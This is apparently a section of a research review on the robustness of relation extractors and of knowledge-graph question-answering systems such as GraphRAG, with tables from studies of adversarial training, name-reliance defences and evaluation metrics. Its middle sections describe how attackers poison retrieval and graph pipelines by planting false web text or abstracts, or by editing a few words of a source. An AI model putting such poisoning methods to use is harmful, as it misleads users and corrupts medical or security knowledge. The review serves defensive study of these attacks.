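These are the percent accuracies of FineCL with ordinary training and with READ, on samples of 1,000 sentences. The PGD attack alters embeddings, while the other three alter the text.

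| Test set | Training | Clean | PGD | TextBugger | BAE | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval | Ordinary | 92.7 | 42.2 | 39.2 | 30.5 | 15.9 |
| SemEval | READ | 93.1 | 51.5 | 42.6 | 32.5 | 18.8 |
| Re-TACRED | Ordinary | 90.1 | 56.4 | 31.7 | 41.4 | 27.6 |
| Re-TACRED | READ | 91.3 | 76.2 | 34.0 | 49.6 | 38.9 |
| Wiki80 | Ordinary | 96.1 | 58.7 | 26.3 | 37.8 | 8.5 |
| Wiki80 | READ | 96.7 | 76.3 | 28.8 | 40.0 | 10.7 |

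READ helped most against PGD, the attack it imitates in training, with gains of 9 to 20 points. Under TextFooler, accuracy rose by 11 points on Re-TACRED but only from 8.5% to 10.7% on Wiki80, where the attack still overturned 89% of the correct answers. The gain on SemEval was 2.9 points, or less than one point if the paper's other figure for the undefended model, 18.1%, is correct. TextFooler needed only slightly more queries per sentence against READ, 253 instead of 227 on Re-TACRED and 112 instead of 111 on Wiki80.

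The transfer is probably weak because the training shifts many word embeddings slightly, while TextFooler replaces a few words with synonyms whose embeddings can lie well outside the limit ε. It is less clear why Re-TACRED gained so much more than the other two datasets. It is the only one where most sentences have no listed relation. If READ made the model less likely to change its "no relation" answers, accuracy would rise even without any improvement on sentences that state a relation. Li and colleagues don't report results by class.

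On SemEval, under TextFooler, the model scored 16.5% with neither of READ's two additions, 16.3% with only the separate tables, 18.8% with only the clean context words, and 18.8% with both. The separate tables therefore contributed nothing to robustness in this test.

READ also did little to reduce reliance on names. On Wiki80, names made up 36.4% of the words TextFooler changed before the training and 35.4% after. The success rate of changes to names fell from 84.2% to 80.0%.

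On the full, unaltered test sets, READ raised FineCL's score by 0.6 points on SemEval, 1.6 on Re-TACRED and 0.4 on Wiki80. With 1% of the SemEval training data, the gain was 2.4 points. Training a model takes 20 to 60 minutes on one GPU, but Li and colleagues searched over 27 combinations of settings for each experiment, which multiplies the total training time. The search may also account for part of the gains on unaltered text, because FineCL without READ used its published settings. On Re-TACRED, an ordinary RoBERTa with no adversarial training scored 88.7, the same as FineCL with READ.

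### Reducing reliance on names

Some defences deal with names directly. Masking replaces each name with a marker such as "subject, person", both in training and in use. Substitution replaces each name with another name. A causal method from 2023 moves the name's embedding to the centre of a region spanned by its neighbours, so the model receives a blend of the original name and similar ones.

The variational method of Mensah and colleagues mixes each name's embedding with random noise, as described earlier. To stop the model from simply learning to make the noise very small, training adds a penalty:

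total loss = classification loss + α × KL( N(μ, σ²) ‖ N(0, 1) )

The KL term measures how far the distribution for a name is from a standard normal distribution, which is the same for every name and so carries no information about any of them. Keeping more detail about a name increases this term, so the model learns to keep only detail that improves classification enough to outweigh the increase.

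Mensah and colleagues compared the four methods on general, financial and biomedical text. The table gives LUKE's F1 on the test sentences before and after random name changes.

| Method | TACRED, original | New names | REFinD, original | New names | BioRED, original | New names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1 | 63.8 | 75.0 | 73.4 | 56.9 | 51.8 |
| Masking | 63.6 | 61.7 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 53.2 | 40.2 |
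| Substitution | 66.6 | 60.3 | 74.3 | 72.9 | 56.2 | 46.7 |
| Causal | 68.6 | 64.8 | 74.5 | 73.8 | 58.3 | 53.4 |
| Variational | 70.4 | 66.5 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 61.2 | 58.7 |

A small drop in score on altered text isn't enough to recommend a defence. On TACRED, changing the names lowered the masked model's score by 1.9 points and the undefended model's by 7.3, but the undefended model still scored higher on the new names, 63.8 against 61.7.

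If masking hides every name, changing the names should not affect the score. The score stayed the same on REFinD but fell by 13 points on BioRED, so either the masking missed some mentions or the altered BioRED test set differed in more than its names.

The variational method recovered 2.7 of the 7.3 points that LUKE lost on TACRED, but lowered its score on the original sentences by 0.7 points. With RoBERTa, it raised F1 on the new names from 61.5 to 67.2 and left clean F1 almost unchanged. The causal method performed similarly with RoBERTa, reaching 67.5 on the new names. On financial text, the gains were under 2 points, but the undefended models had also lost less, 1.6 points for LUKE and 2.4 for RoBERTa.

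Using names less does not make a model better at using the context. On REFinD with new names, F1 fell from 74.0 to 54.6 as Mensah and colleagues narrowed the test to the sentences with the noisiest names, where the model had to rely most on the other words. These tests also used random names, and nobody searched for names that would make the defended models fail.

Counterfactual correction leaves the trained model alone and adjusts its answers. Mensah and colleagues mention a version from 2022 but did not include it in their comparison. The basic idea is to run the model twice, once on the full sentence and once on the names alone, and subtract part of the second result:

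corrected score = score from the full sentence − λ × score from the names alone

In the sentence about Elon Musk at a SpaceX press conference, the model would give "founder" a high score from the two names alone. Most of the full sentence's score for "founder" would also come from the names, so the subtraction would remove it. If the text said that he founded the company, the full sentence should score higher than the names alone, and some of the score would remain. The method needs no retraining, but it doubles the number of model runs, and λ has to suit the data. If λ is too large, the correction also removes the useful information in names.

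### Choosing which sentences to add

Retraining a large language model on every altered sentence takes a lot of compute, so Zhu and colleagues, who built RUIE-Bench, selected the sentences that were hardest for the model. They first fine-tuned KnowCoder on ordinary data and used GPT-4 and simple rules to make altered versions of the training sentences. They then measured the model's loss on every altered sentence and fine-tuned it on the 10% with the highest loss. In the next round, they measured the loss again with the updated model and fine-tuned it on the highest 5%. The procedure stops when a round improves F1 on held-out data by less than 0.3 points.

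The table gives the relation F1 of three versions of KnowCoder. The last column covers the two relation datasets outside the benchmark.

| Extra training data | Unaltered | Names replaced | Extended | Typos | Lower case | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 60.6 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 52.8 | 40.4 |
| All altered sentences | 83.1 | 66.0 | 82.9 | 81.1 | 79.8 | 47.4 |
| The hardest 15% | 82.2 | 66.5 | 82.5 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 54.6 |

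The selected 15% worked as well as the full set on the benchmark and better on the other datasets, where it raised F1 by 14 points over the model trained with no extra data. Zhu and colleagues suspect that training on the full set led to overfitting. The gain on other datasets is the most useful result, because the benchmark tests the same kinds of changes that appear in the extra training data. The biggest benchmark gain, 28.5 points on lower-case text, shows mainly that a model can learn to handle text without capitals when trained on such text. New names still lowered the retrained model's score on the NYT sentences by 21.5 points.

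The method saves less than the 15% suggests, because it still requires generating every altered sentence and running the model on each one twice to find the hardest. By Chen and colleagues' accounting, that scoring takes 2 units of computation per altered sentence, and training once on the hardest 15% adds about 0.45. The total is about 2.45, compared with 3 for training once on all of them. The saving becomes large only if training goes through the data several times.

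Selecting by loss is also risky, because a mislabelled sentence produces a high loss too. If GPT-4 accidentally changed the relation, or the original NYT label was wrong, the procedure is likely to pick that sentence. Zhu and colleagues accept that the quality of the altered data may limit the gains.

He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SSDAU*, generate new training sentences and filter them for quality. Their program splits each training sentence into the two entities and the words that express the relation, then swaps in similar pieces from other sentences with the same kind of label. It discards results that stray from the original topic or no longer seem to fit the label. Averaged over four versions of two datasets, F1 rose from 90.7 to 92.0, and from 75.8 to 79.8 with only 10% of the training data. The gain varied by model. On NYT, the extractor CasRel improved by 2.6 points, but another,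 SPN, did not improve.

Adding unfiltered sentences can lower a model's scores. In the same study, sentences from a language model lowered average F1 to 87.9. Li and colleagues had mixed results with ChatGPT. Its extra sentences raised FineCL's F1 on SemEval from 51.6 to 54.1 with 1% of the training data but lowered accuracy on Wiki80 from 72.7 to 72.0.

He and colleagues also describe SSDAU as robust to perturbation, but they use the word in an unusual sense. They added unrelated scientific facts to the training data and left the test sentences unaltered. F1 fell by an average of 9% with SSDAU and 24% with older augmentation methods. This measures tolerance of irrelevant training data and is weak evidence of how an extractor would handle reworded text.

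### Guarantees against word substitution

All of these defences rest on trial: an attack failed more often than before, but a better attack might succeed. Certified robustness replaces the trial with a proof. For each word w_i in a sentence, someone fixes a set A(w_i) of permitted replacements, including the word itself. The model is certified on the sentence if

F(S′) = y for every S′ that takes each of its words from the permitted sets

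If five words in a sentence can each be replaced with any of eight alternatives, the proof has to cover 9⁵ = 59,049 versions of the sentence. Two techniques avoid checking them one by one.

Interval bounds can prove that no permitted combination of word replacements will change the model's answer. For each number in a word's embedding, the program finds the lowest and highest value among the permitted replacements. It then calculates a range for each number in the next layer, and so on to the output. The proof succeeds if the lowest score in the correct label's range is above the highest score in every other label's range. These ranges can be wider than the true ones and they widen with each layer, so in a deep network they soon become too wide to prove anything, unless training has kept them narrow.

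The other technique, voting, makes many random versions of the sentence from the permitted sets, classifies each one, and returns the most common label. Changing a few words of the input changes only part of the pool of random versions, so it cannot overturn the vote if the winning label leads by a large enough margin. This works with any model, but each answer takes hundreds or thousands of model runs, and the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

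Either way, the guarantee covers only replacements from the permitted sets, not unlisted synonyms, added clauses, changes in word order or misspellings. It also ensures only that the answer stays the same, which is wrong if a replacement changes the relation. If the permitted set for "director" included "theater", the certified model would have to keep reporting a job that the sentence no longer states.

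Relation extraction makes both problems worse, because a single word often expresses the relation and changes to names often do the most damage. Allowing several hundred thousand names would produce ranges too wide for any useful proof. Certified accuracy can also mislead, since a program that always answers "no relation" would score 78.6% on the TACRED test set.

None of the defence studies described here offers such a certificate, and it is unclear whether anyone has computed one for a relation extractor.

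### Does a defence carry over to other attacks?

READ's results suggest that protection is fairly specific to the type of attack, since its gains against PGD were much larger than those against most of the attacks that change words. The broadest test of this comes from a neighbouring field, text scoring. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studied search models, which rate how well a passage fits a query, and reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers. Like relation classifiers, these models turn text into numbers that an attacker can try to shift.

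They trained each model in several ways and ran every attack against every version. The table shows the results for rerankers, the models that put search results in their final order. The two middle columns give the average number of edits an attacker needed to lift an irrelevant passage to first place, so higher is better. The next column shows how often inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage raised the passage's score. The last column gives ranking quality on ordinary searches.

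| Training | Edits needed, swaps chosen by gradient | Edits needed, swaps chosen by a language model | Inserted sentence succeeds | Clean ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62 | 88 | 21.1% | 61.5 |
| Typos and simple word edits | 106 | 115 | 23.0% | 62.1 |
| Swaps chosen by gradient | 178 | 111 | 21.8% | 61.5 |
| PGD on embeddings | 76 | 91 | 20.1% | 62.2 |
| Inserted sentences | 52 | 83 | 0.2% | 61.9 |
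| All four combined | 151 | 116 | 0.3% | 62.4 |

Training against word swaps did not help against inserted sentences, and training against inserted sentences made the reranker slightly easier to fool with swaps. Protection carried over only partly even between two kinds of word swap. Training on swaps chosen by gradient nearly tripled the number of edits the gradient attack needed, but increased the number needed by only about a quarter when a language model chose the swaps.

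The pattern varied by model. Training reward models on inserted sentences also made them harder to fool with swaps, more so than training them with PGD. Training on paraphrases gave weak and inconsistent results throughout.

Combining the methods gave the broadest protection, with no loss in ranking quality. But swaps chosen by a language model still succeeded against the combined reranker in 92.4% of cases, compared with 93.8% after ordinary training. These attacks allowed up to 512 rounds of edits, enough to rewrite a passage completely, so the number of edits is more informative than the success rate. Tamber and colleagues warn that with a smaller limit, the same models would have looked much safer than they are.

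Relation extraction has no comparable test. The closest is by Zhu and colleagues, who retrained KnowCoder on a mix of new names, added clauses, typos and lower-case text. The retrained model improved on all four, but they did not run a search such as TextFooler against it, so its resistance to an attacker who chooses the words is unknown.

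## What happens when wrong relations enter a working system?

Even a well-defended extractor makes mistakes, and a deployed system stores them alongside its correct facts. *LinearRAG* (2025) gives the example "Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity". An extractor that misses the word "not" stores the triple (Einstein, won Nobel Prize for, theory of relativity). When a user asks why Einstein won the prize, the system retrieves this triple, and a language model turns it into a fluent wrong answer, which the user may read without ever seeing the original sentence.

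### From a wrong fact to wrong answers

Many systems that answer questions from an extracted graph follow a design called GraphRAG. A language model extracts entities and relations from a collection of documents, and the system joins them into a knowledge graph. For each question, the system retrieves the relevant part of the graph and passes it to a language model, which writes the answer. Plain retrieval uses no graph and gives the model passages from the original text instead.

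One stored relation can affect several answers. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to detect the Stuxnet malware and how to protect a computer against it. Both answers depend on the technique Stuxnet uses, so if the graph has the wrong technique, both are likely to be wrong.

Extraction errors can do a lot of damage even without an attacker. In *Don't Worry About Quality*, Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026) had five language models build graphs from the same documents, then used each graph to answer 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several passages. One question-answering system, HippoRAG2, had an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) of 66.2 with the graph from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite but only 22.8 with the graph from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. The errors in the graphs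 included reversed relations, relations attached to the wrong entity, and missing links.

Answers based on a graph can be worse than those based on plain retrieval. *MemGraphRAG* (2026) reports that graph systems found more of the relevant material for a set of medical questions but also retrieved a lot of irrelevant material. It attributes this partly to extracting triples from each passage separately, which lets contradictory ones into the same graph.

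### How errors compound, and when repetition helps

Suppose an answer depends on a chain of k facts and each is right with probability p. If the errors are independent and one wrong fact spoils the answer, then

probability that the chain is right = pᵏ

If each fact is right 90% of the time, a chain of three facts is right 73% of the time (0.9³), and a chain of five is right 59% of the time.

Missing facts also break chains of reasoning. *Enhancing Small Language Models Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding* (2026) describes a system that works out how two relatives in a story are related. Its extraction step found about 71% of the facts in each story, so a chain of three facts would be complete only about 36% of the time. An early mistake, such as mistaking a sister for a cousin, can spoil every later step.

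Repetition works in the other direction. If three sentences state the same fact and the extractor misreads each with probability 0.2, a majority vote is wrong only when it misreads at least two:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The error rate falls from 20% to about 10%, and with five sentences it falls to about 6%.

These figures assume that errors are independent, which isn't true when the model relies on a shortcut that works the same way across sentences. All the sentences about a fact contain the same two entities, so a model that guesses from names can make the same mistake each time. Suppose such a shortcut makes the extractor misread every mention of 10% of the facts, and independent errors bring the total error rate to 20% per sentence. A vote over three sentences is then wrong 13% of the time, and adding more sentences can't bring this below 10%. If all the errors are shared, the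 vote is wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single sentence.

Using several extractors has the same problem if they share shortcuts. For example, Rosenman and colleagues chose sentences that SpanBERT was likely to get wrong, and three other extractors often got them wrong too.

Repetition can also introduce errors if the system stores a relation after extracting it only once. Suppose two people appear together in 50 sentences that state no relation between them. If the extractor wrongly reports a relation in 2% of such sentences, the chance of at least one false triple is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Famous people who often appear together would be especially likely to acquire false relations this way.

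Many extracted facts have only one mention, so a system cannot check them against other mentions. *Automated assembly of molecular mechanisms at scale from text mining and curated databases* (2023) describes INDRA, a system that collected statements about molecular biology from 567,507 articles and several databases. Of its roughly 900,000 distinct statements, 63% came from a single sentence or database entry. The statement that the protein TP53 binds MDM2, by contrast, had 2,494 pieces of evidence.

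### Misread texts and false texts

A false fact can enter a graph because the extractor misread a true text, as in the Einstein example, or because it correctly read a false one. A more robust extractor prevents only misreading. If a web page contains the false claim that Stuxnet uses a certain technique, an extractor that reports this relation is working correctly. The risk of false text therefore depends on who can change the sources.

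Anyone can publish a web page, and many people can edit Wikipedia. *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can only ask a system questions and add text to public sites that the system is likely to collect.

Researchers write their own scientific abstracts. Journals review papers before publication, but preprint servers check them less thoroughly, and some medical knowledge graphs include preprints.

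Security firms write most reports on cyber-attacks, but attackers control some of the evidence and can plant false clues in it. Services that combine reports from many firms can also mix up separate incidents or pass on a report that someone has altered.

A company's internal records are harder for outsiders to change, though outsiders do write some of them, such as invoices, job applications and incoming emails. The greater risk may be that the model misreads these records. Ma and colleagues point out that a company may have to process sensitive documents on its own hardware, which limits the size of the model it can use.

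### Editing a few words of a source

In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether small edits to a text could mislead a question-answering system. They reported changing 60 of the 134,072 words in Wikipedia's page on the Russo-Ukrainian War. The edits were meant to preserve each passage's meaning while making it harder for the system to recognise repeated mentions of the same entity. The accuracy of Microsoft's GraphRAG fell from 95% to 50%, and that of a similar system, LightRAG, from 90% to 45%.

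The test was small. GPT-4o wrote 20 to 30 questions per document, people reviewed them, and a language model judged the answers. All the published accuracies are multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 questions. The main result would then be a fall from 19 correct answers to 10, which is unlikely to be chance. Replacing words with synonyms, in the style of TextFooler, lowered GraphRAG's accuracy only to 85%, which would be a difference of two questions and could easily be chance.

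The word counts are also doubtful. The study lists *The Little Prince*, another of its test documents, at 94,496 words, but English translations have about 17,000. If Wen and colleagues counted characters rather than words, the Wikipedia page would have roughly 24,000 words, and the 60 edits would still affect a very small share of the text, about 0.25% instead of 0.045%.

A bigger uncertainty is how much of the loss came from misreading, because Wen and colleagues don't report asking people to answer the questions from the altered page. If an edit makes it unclear whom a sentence is about, a human reader may also lose track.

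The edits may not have caused all of the damage to the graph. About 274 of GraphRAG's 379 original relations disappeared after 60 words were changed, leaving only 28%. But language models can extract slightly different relations each time they process a text, and the study doesn't compare two graphs built from the same unaltered page.

The edits were also made to a copy of the page. On Wikipedia itself, other editors might have reversed them before any system collected the text.

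### Adding false text to the sources

Chen and colleagues found that common methods of planting false text work much less well on graph systems than on plain retrieval. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o judged that the system's answer supported the attacker's false claim. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three sets of questions. GraphRAG's global search uses summaries of large parts of the graph, while its local search uses entities and relations close to the question.

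| Attack | Plain retrieval | GraphRAG, global search | GraphRAG, local search | HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 79.8 | 10.7 | 40.1 | 45.6 |
| CorruptRAG | 79.9 | 18.7 | 54.1 | 52.4 |
| GRAG-Poison | 79.5 | 10.7 | 53.8 | 46.9 |
| KEPo, several targets at once | 80.8 | 33.1 | 73.1 | 62.8 |

Chen and colleagues caution that these results do not show that GraphRAG is robust, because the older attacks were bad at changing the graph. KEPo, the attack they designed for graph systems, succeeded in 73.1% of cases with local search.

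Liang and colleagues found a smaller gap. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 57.6% to 68.4% of questions with GraphRAG and 69.5% to 97.4% with plain retrieval, depending on the subject. One reason may be that their success rate for untargeted attacks counts every wrong answer, including those the system would have given without an attack.

They suggest two reasons why the graph offers some protection. The language model that extracts relations may leave out parts of the false text, especially when it also reads a true version. The system also favours entities with many links, and a newly invented claim usually has few. Neither reason means that the system can recognise a false statement. An extractor that captured every relation in its sources could even make this kind of attack easier.

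This evidence therefore contradicts the result of Wen and colleagues less than it seems to. They edited text the system already used, whereas the other attacks had to get new text into the graph and then into the answer.

### False abstracts in a medical knowledge graph

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, studied graphs that researchers use to look for new uses of drugs. Their graph came from 3,818,528 papers and linked 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes. A separate program used these links to rank drugs by relevance to a disease. Adding one computer-written abstract moved 71.3% of the drugs they tested from the top 1,000 to the top ten for the target disease.

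This attack relied mainly on the extractor correctly reading a false claim, but extractors also misread text. In a simpler test, Yang and colleagues took 2,000 drug-disease pairs with no link in the graph, put each pair's names into a real abstract about something else, and ran four extractors on the results. Each extractor reported a relation for at least 30% of the pairs. When a program also replaced 60% of the words at random, which made much of the text meaningless, each still reported a relation for at least 20%.

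When papers disagreed about the relation between two entities, a majority vote decided which relation entered the graph. The vote gives no protection when the false abstract is the only text that links the two entities. Rare and new drugs, which have fewer genuine papers, were easier to promote. Larger graphs with more kinds of entities were harder to manipulate, and a graph built from preprints was easier to manipulate than one of the same size built from peer-reviewed papers.

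Yang and colleagues measured how a computer's ranking changed, but not whether doctors prescribed or companies developed different drugs. A researcher who looked up the evidence for a surprising result would find one unfamiliar abstract. The main danger is that nobody checks the evidence, and *Desiderata for a biomedical knowledge network* describes such graphs as a "source of truth" for language models.

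### ARBITRA and altered reports on cyber-attacks

In *ARBITRA*, Jin and Shin (2026) tested both misread and misleading text. Their system lists the techniques described in a cyber-attack report, using labels from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It performs information extraction but not relation extraction, because it outputs a list of techniques rather than pairs of entities.

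ARBITRA has three fine-tuned language models read the whole report and propose techniques. It accepts any technique that all three propose. For the others, the models write arguments for and against, and another language model rates the strength of each from 0 to 1. In the simplest case, where no argument answers another, the supporting arguments combine as

S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

The opposing arguments combine into A in the same way, and the technique's score is

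score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (S − A)

Two supporting arguments of strength 0.6 and 0.5 give S = 0.8. If the only opposing argument has strength 0.4, the score is 0.7. ARBITRA keeps techniques that score at least 0.5, so the support has to be at least as strong as the opposition.

Jin and Shin made three altered versions of 31 test reports and left the correct answers unchanged:

- **Conflicting claims:** added statements say that the attackers used techniques they did not use.
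- **Mixed reports:** sentences from unrelated reports appear among the original ones.
- **Rewording:** the text describes the same behaviour with fewer telling keywords and tool names.

The table gives precision and recall in percent. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced, processed each report once without fine-tuning.

| System | Unaltered | Conflicting claims | Mixed reports | Rewording |
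|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARBITRA | 72.2 / 63.5 | 66.2 / 57.6 | 65.7 / 55.1 | 69.6 / 54.5 |
| One fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini | 67.6 / 53.0 | 60.0 / 55.7 | 59.6 / 53.3 | 65.5 / 51.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33.5 / 56.1 | 26.6 / 51.2 | 27.8 / 50.4 | 32.0 / 51.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.1 / 51.0 | 28.4 / 46.1 | 28.6 / 44.6 | 32.8 / 45.7 |

ARBITRA had the highest precision and recall on all four versions. Jin and Shin also conclude that it loses only about half as much precision as the GPT models, with an average fall of 7.0%, compared with 14.0% for GPT-5.5 and 12.2% for GPT-5.4. These percentages are relative to each system's starting precision, which was much higher for ARBITRA. In percentage points, ARBITRA lost slightly more precision, 5.0 on average, compared with 4.7 for GPT-5.5 and 4.2 for GPT-5.4. It also lost more recall, 7.8 points on average compared with 5.2 and 5.5. Its main advantage is its higher starting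 precision, which comes mostly from fine-tuning, since a single fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini already had a precision of 67.6%.

The advantage may be smaller on other reports, because every technique in these 31 reports also appeared in the training data. On a second set of unaltered reports, which included some labels absent from training, GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 60.3 and ARBITRA had 51.6.

The three alterations test different abilities. A system that misses a technique after rewording has misread the report, because the report still describes it. A system that accepts an added false claim may have correctly read a false report, unless other parts of the report show that the claim is wrong. With mixed reports, the added sentences may be true of another attack, and the system has to work out that they don't belong. ARBITRA's arguments can help if the report contains evidence against a claim, but a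 consistent false report would contain none.

The system also accepts unanimous proposals without any arguments. Its three models learned from the same collection of reports and have closely related base models, so they may well share some errors.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

None of these studies reports a real attack on an extracted knowledge graph. The closest case, which Jin and Shin cite, is Olympic Destroyer, the malware used against the 2018 Winter Olympics. Its makers, whom investigators later identified as the Sandworm group, built it to look like the work of another group, Lazarus. They were trying to mislead investigators rather than software. But if a security firm had believed the false clues and blamed Lazarus in a report, even a perfect extractor would have stored the wrong culprit.

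Ordinary errors in real systems are better documented. *Humans and machines in biomedical knowledge curation* describes a 2019 review in which Hoyt and colleagues checked 2,989 statements that INDRA had collected from biomedical papers using two reading programs. They judged 30.7% correct, 48.6% in need of correction and 20.7% impossible to correct. A statement counted as correct only if every detail matched what a careful person would have recorded. The most common error was a misidentified name. Others included swapping the subject and object, missing a negation, and reporting a relation that the sentence did not state.

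Inconsistent naming can cause errors even when every report is accurate. Jin and Shin note that security firms used at least four names for the group behind the SolarWinds attack before they agreed that the names referred to the same group. A system that didn't link these names would store them as separate groups and divide the evidence among them.

### Safeguards around the extractor

The most basic safeguard is to record where each fact came from. INDRA stores the source sentence and the publication's identifier for every mention. A user can then check a surprising fact, and an operator can remove everything that came from a retracted paper or an altered page.

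A system can also use the source text when it answers. Ma and colleagues built one that uses the graph mainly to find relevant passages, which it then gives to the answering model. When the graph has no clear candidate, the system searches the text directly. Its F1 on HotpotQA stayed between 66.4 and 70.6 with all five graphs, including the one from Qwen3-1.7B that reduced HippoRAG2's F1 to 22.8. In the Einstein example, the answering model would probably receive the original sentence, including the word "not". This safeguard helps when the extractor misreads a page, but not when the page itself is false, because the answering model then receives the false statement directly.

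Agreement between sources helps against both kinds of error if the sources are independent. An edit to one Wikipedia page doesn't change a newspaper's account of the same event. But ten websites that copy one press release count as one source, and an attacker can publish the same false claim in several places. Requiring two sources would also remove the 63% of INDRA's statements that have only one piece of evidence, many of which must be true. The rule would exclude new discoveries most often, because at first only one paper reports them.

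Filters that look for suspicious text or links have had mixed results. The detectors Wen and colleagues tried found few of the team's edits, with F1 scores of 13 or less out of 100. A strict filter tested by Yang and colleagues blocked many false links but also removed many real ones.

Human review works best when the system has misread a sentence, because a reviewer can compare the stored fact with the source. It is much less reliable when the source itself is false but well written. Reviewers in the study by Yang and colleagues could not easily tell the computer-written abstracts from real ones, so they would need knowledge of the subject or a second source to spot a false claim. ARBITRA makes review easier by showing the arguments for and against each disputed technique, which an analyst can check against the report.

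Reviewing everything is rarely possible. At two minutes per statement, one person would need about 15 years of full-time work to review INDRA's 900,000 statements. Reviewers could start with statements that rest on a single source and affect many answers, and with any statement someone is about to act on, such as one used to choose a drug for a laboratory test.

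## How should robustness be measured for a deployed system?

The studies described so far test several different things under the name of robustness, and an extractor can do well on one and badly on another. Before choosing a test, an operator has to decide which kind of failure would do the most harm.

### Four meanings of robustness

In the formulas below, F is the model, Sᵢ is a test sentence, yᵢ is its correct relation and n is the number of sentences. 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

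Average accuracy over likely changes tells an operator how often the system is right when wording varies as it does in ordinary use:

average = (1/n) Σᵢ E( 1[F(S′) = yᵢ] ), with S′ drawn at random from the likely versions of Sᵢ

Worst-case accuracy is the share of sentences on which no permitted change causes an error. If A(Sᵢ) is the set of permitted versions, including the original, then

worst case = (1/n) Σᵢ min over S′ in A(Sᵢ) of 1[F(S′) = yᵢ]

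An attack such as TextFooler tries only some of the permitted versions of a text, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. A better search may give a lower figure.

Consistency is the share of facts that the system gets right in every wording tested. With m groups of sentences, each stating one fact,

consistency = (1/m) Σ_g 1[F(S) = y_g for every S in group g]

The formula has the same form as the one for worst-case accuracy, but here people write or check the groups of sentences in advance, whereas an attacker searches for the versions that fool one particular model. Some tests require only that the answers in a group agree, so a program that always answers "no relation" gets a perfect score for consistency.

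Accuracy on a new source uses the ordinary formula on different text:

new source = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[F(Sᵢ) = yᵢ], with every (Sᵢ, yᵢ) drawn from the new source

In this invented example, two models read five facts, each in four typical wordings. Model A gets all four wordings right for two facts and three of the four right for each of the other three facts. Model B gets all four wordings right for four facts and none right for the fifth. An attacker then alters one sentence per fact, and both models also read 50 sentences from a new source.

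| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the wordings | 17 of 20 (85%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| All four wordings right | 2 of 5 (40%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Right under attack | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| New source | 35 of 50 (70%) | 31 of 50 (62%) |

Model A does better on the first and last measures, and model B does better on the other two. If the documents repeat each fact several times and the system takes a majority vote, model A gets all five facts right and model B still gets four. If each fact appears only once and its author can choose the wording, model B is safer.

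Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. In a test of language models on science questions, Tran found that swapping easily confused words changed about fifty of each model's answers. No model's accuracy changed much, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Tran also cites a 2026 study by Romanou and colleagues in which a single alteration reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases.

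Many studies report only the difference between accuracy on ordinary and altered text. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out that a model may then look more robust under one accuracy metric than another. Reporting only the difference also makes weak models look more robust, because they have less accuracy to lose.

### Scoring groups of sentences with the same meaning

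*Preserving Knowledge Invariance* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents ROBUST, a consistency test for open information extraction, in which the system has no list of relations and takes the relation's name from the sentence. In one group of test sentences, the first says that Watson has served as Minority Leader since his caucus elected him in 1998. The second puts the election first, and the third mentions it in a clause after his name.

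Qi and colleagues started with the 1,272 sentences of CaRB, an established test with text from the *Wall Street Journal* and Wikipedia. A paraphrasing program wrote ten versions of each sentence with different grammatical structures, and a filter removed those that shared too many words with the others. Annotators then corrected the remaining versions, rewriting any whose meaning had changed, and a second team listed the facts in each one. The finished test has 4,971 sentences in 1,272 groups, about four per group.

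The scoring is less strict than all-or-nothing. For each sentence, the program calculates an F1 score that gives partial credit for partly correct facts. The group then receives the score of its worst sentence:

group score = min over S in the group of F1(S)

Qi and colleagues tested six open extractors and the early 2023 GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, which was given ten solved examples. OpenIE4, ClausIE and OpenIE5 use linguistic rules, RnnOIE and SpanOIE are neural networks trained from scratch, and OpenIE6 builds on BERT.

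| System | F1 on CaRB | F1 on ROBUST | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenIE4 | 53.9 | 33.9 | 20.0 | 37% |
| ClausIE | 45.5 | 29.6 | 15.9 | 35% |
| OpenIE5 | 52.0 | 32.3 | 19.6 | 38% |
| RnnOIE | 49.4 | 29.0 | 20.4 | 41% |
| SpanOIE | 36.0 | 22.6 | 13.4 | 37% |
| OpenIE6 | 55.2 | 35.8 | 19.4 | 35% |
| ChatGPT | 51.6 | 27.5 | 24.1 | 47% |

The six extractors lost 18 points on average. The paper's abstract gives a maximum F1 drop of 23.43, but in the results that number is OpenIE5's drop in precision, and the largest F1 drop among the six is 20.4. SpanOIE lost the fewest points, and Qi and colleagues conclude that it is less sensitive to sentence structure. But it also started with the lowest score, and it lost about the same share of that score as the others did of theirs.

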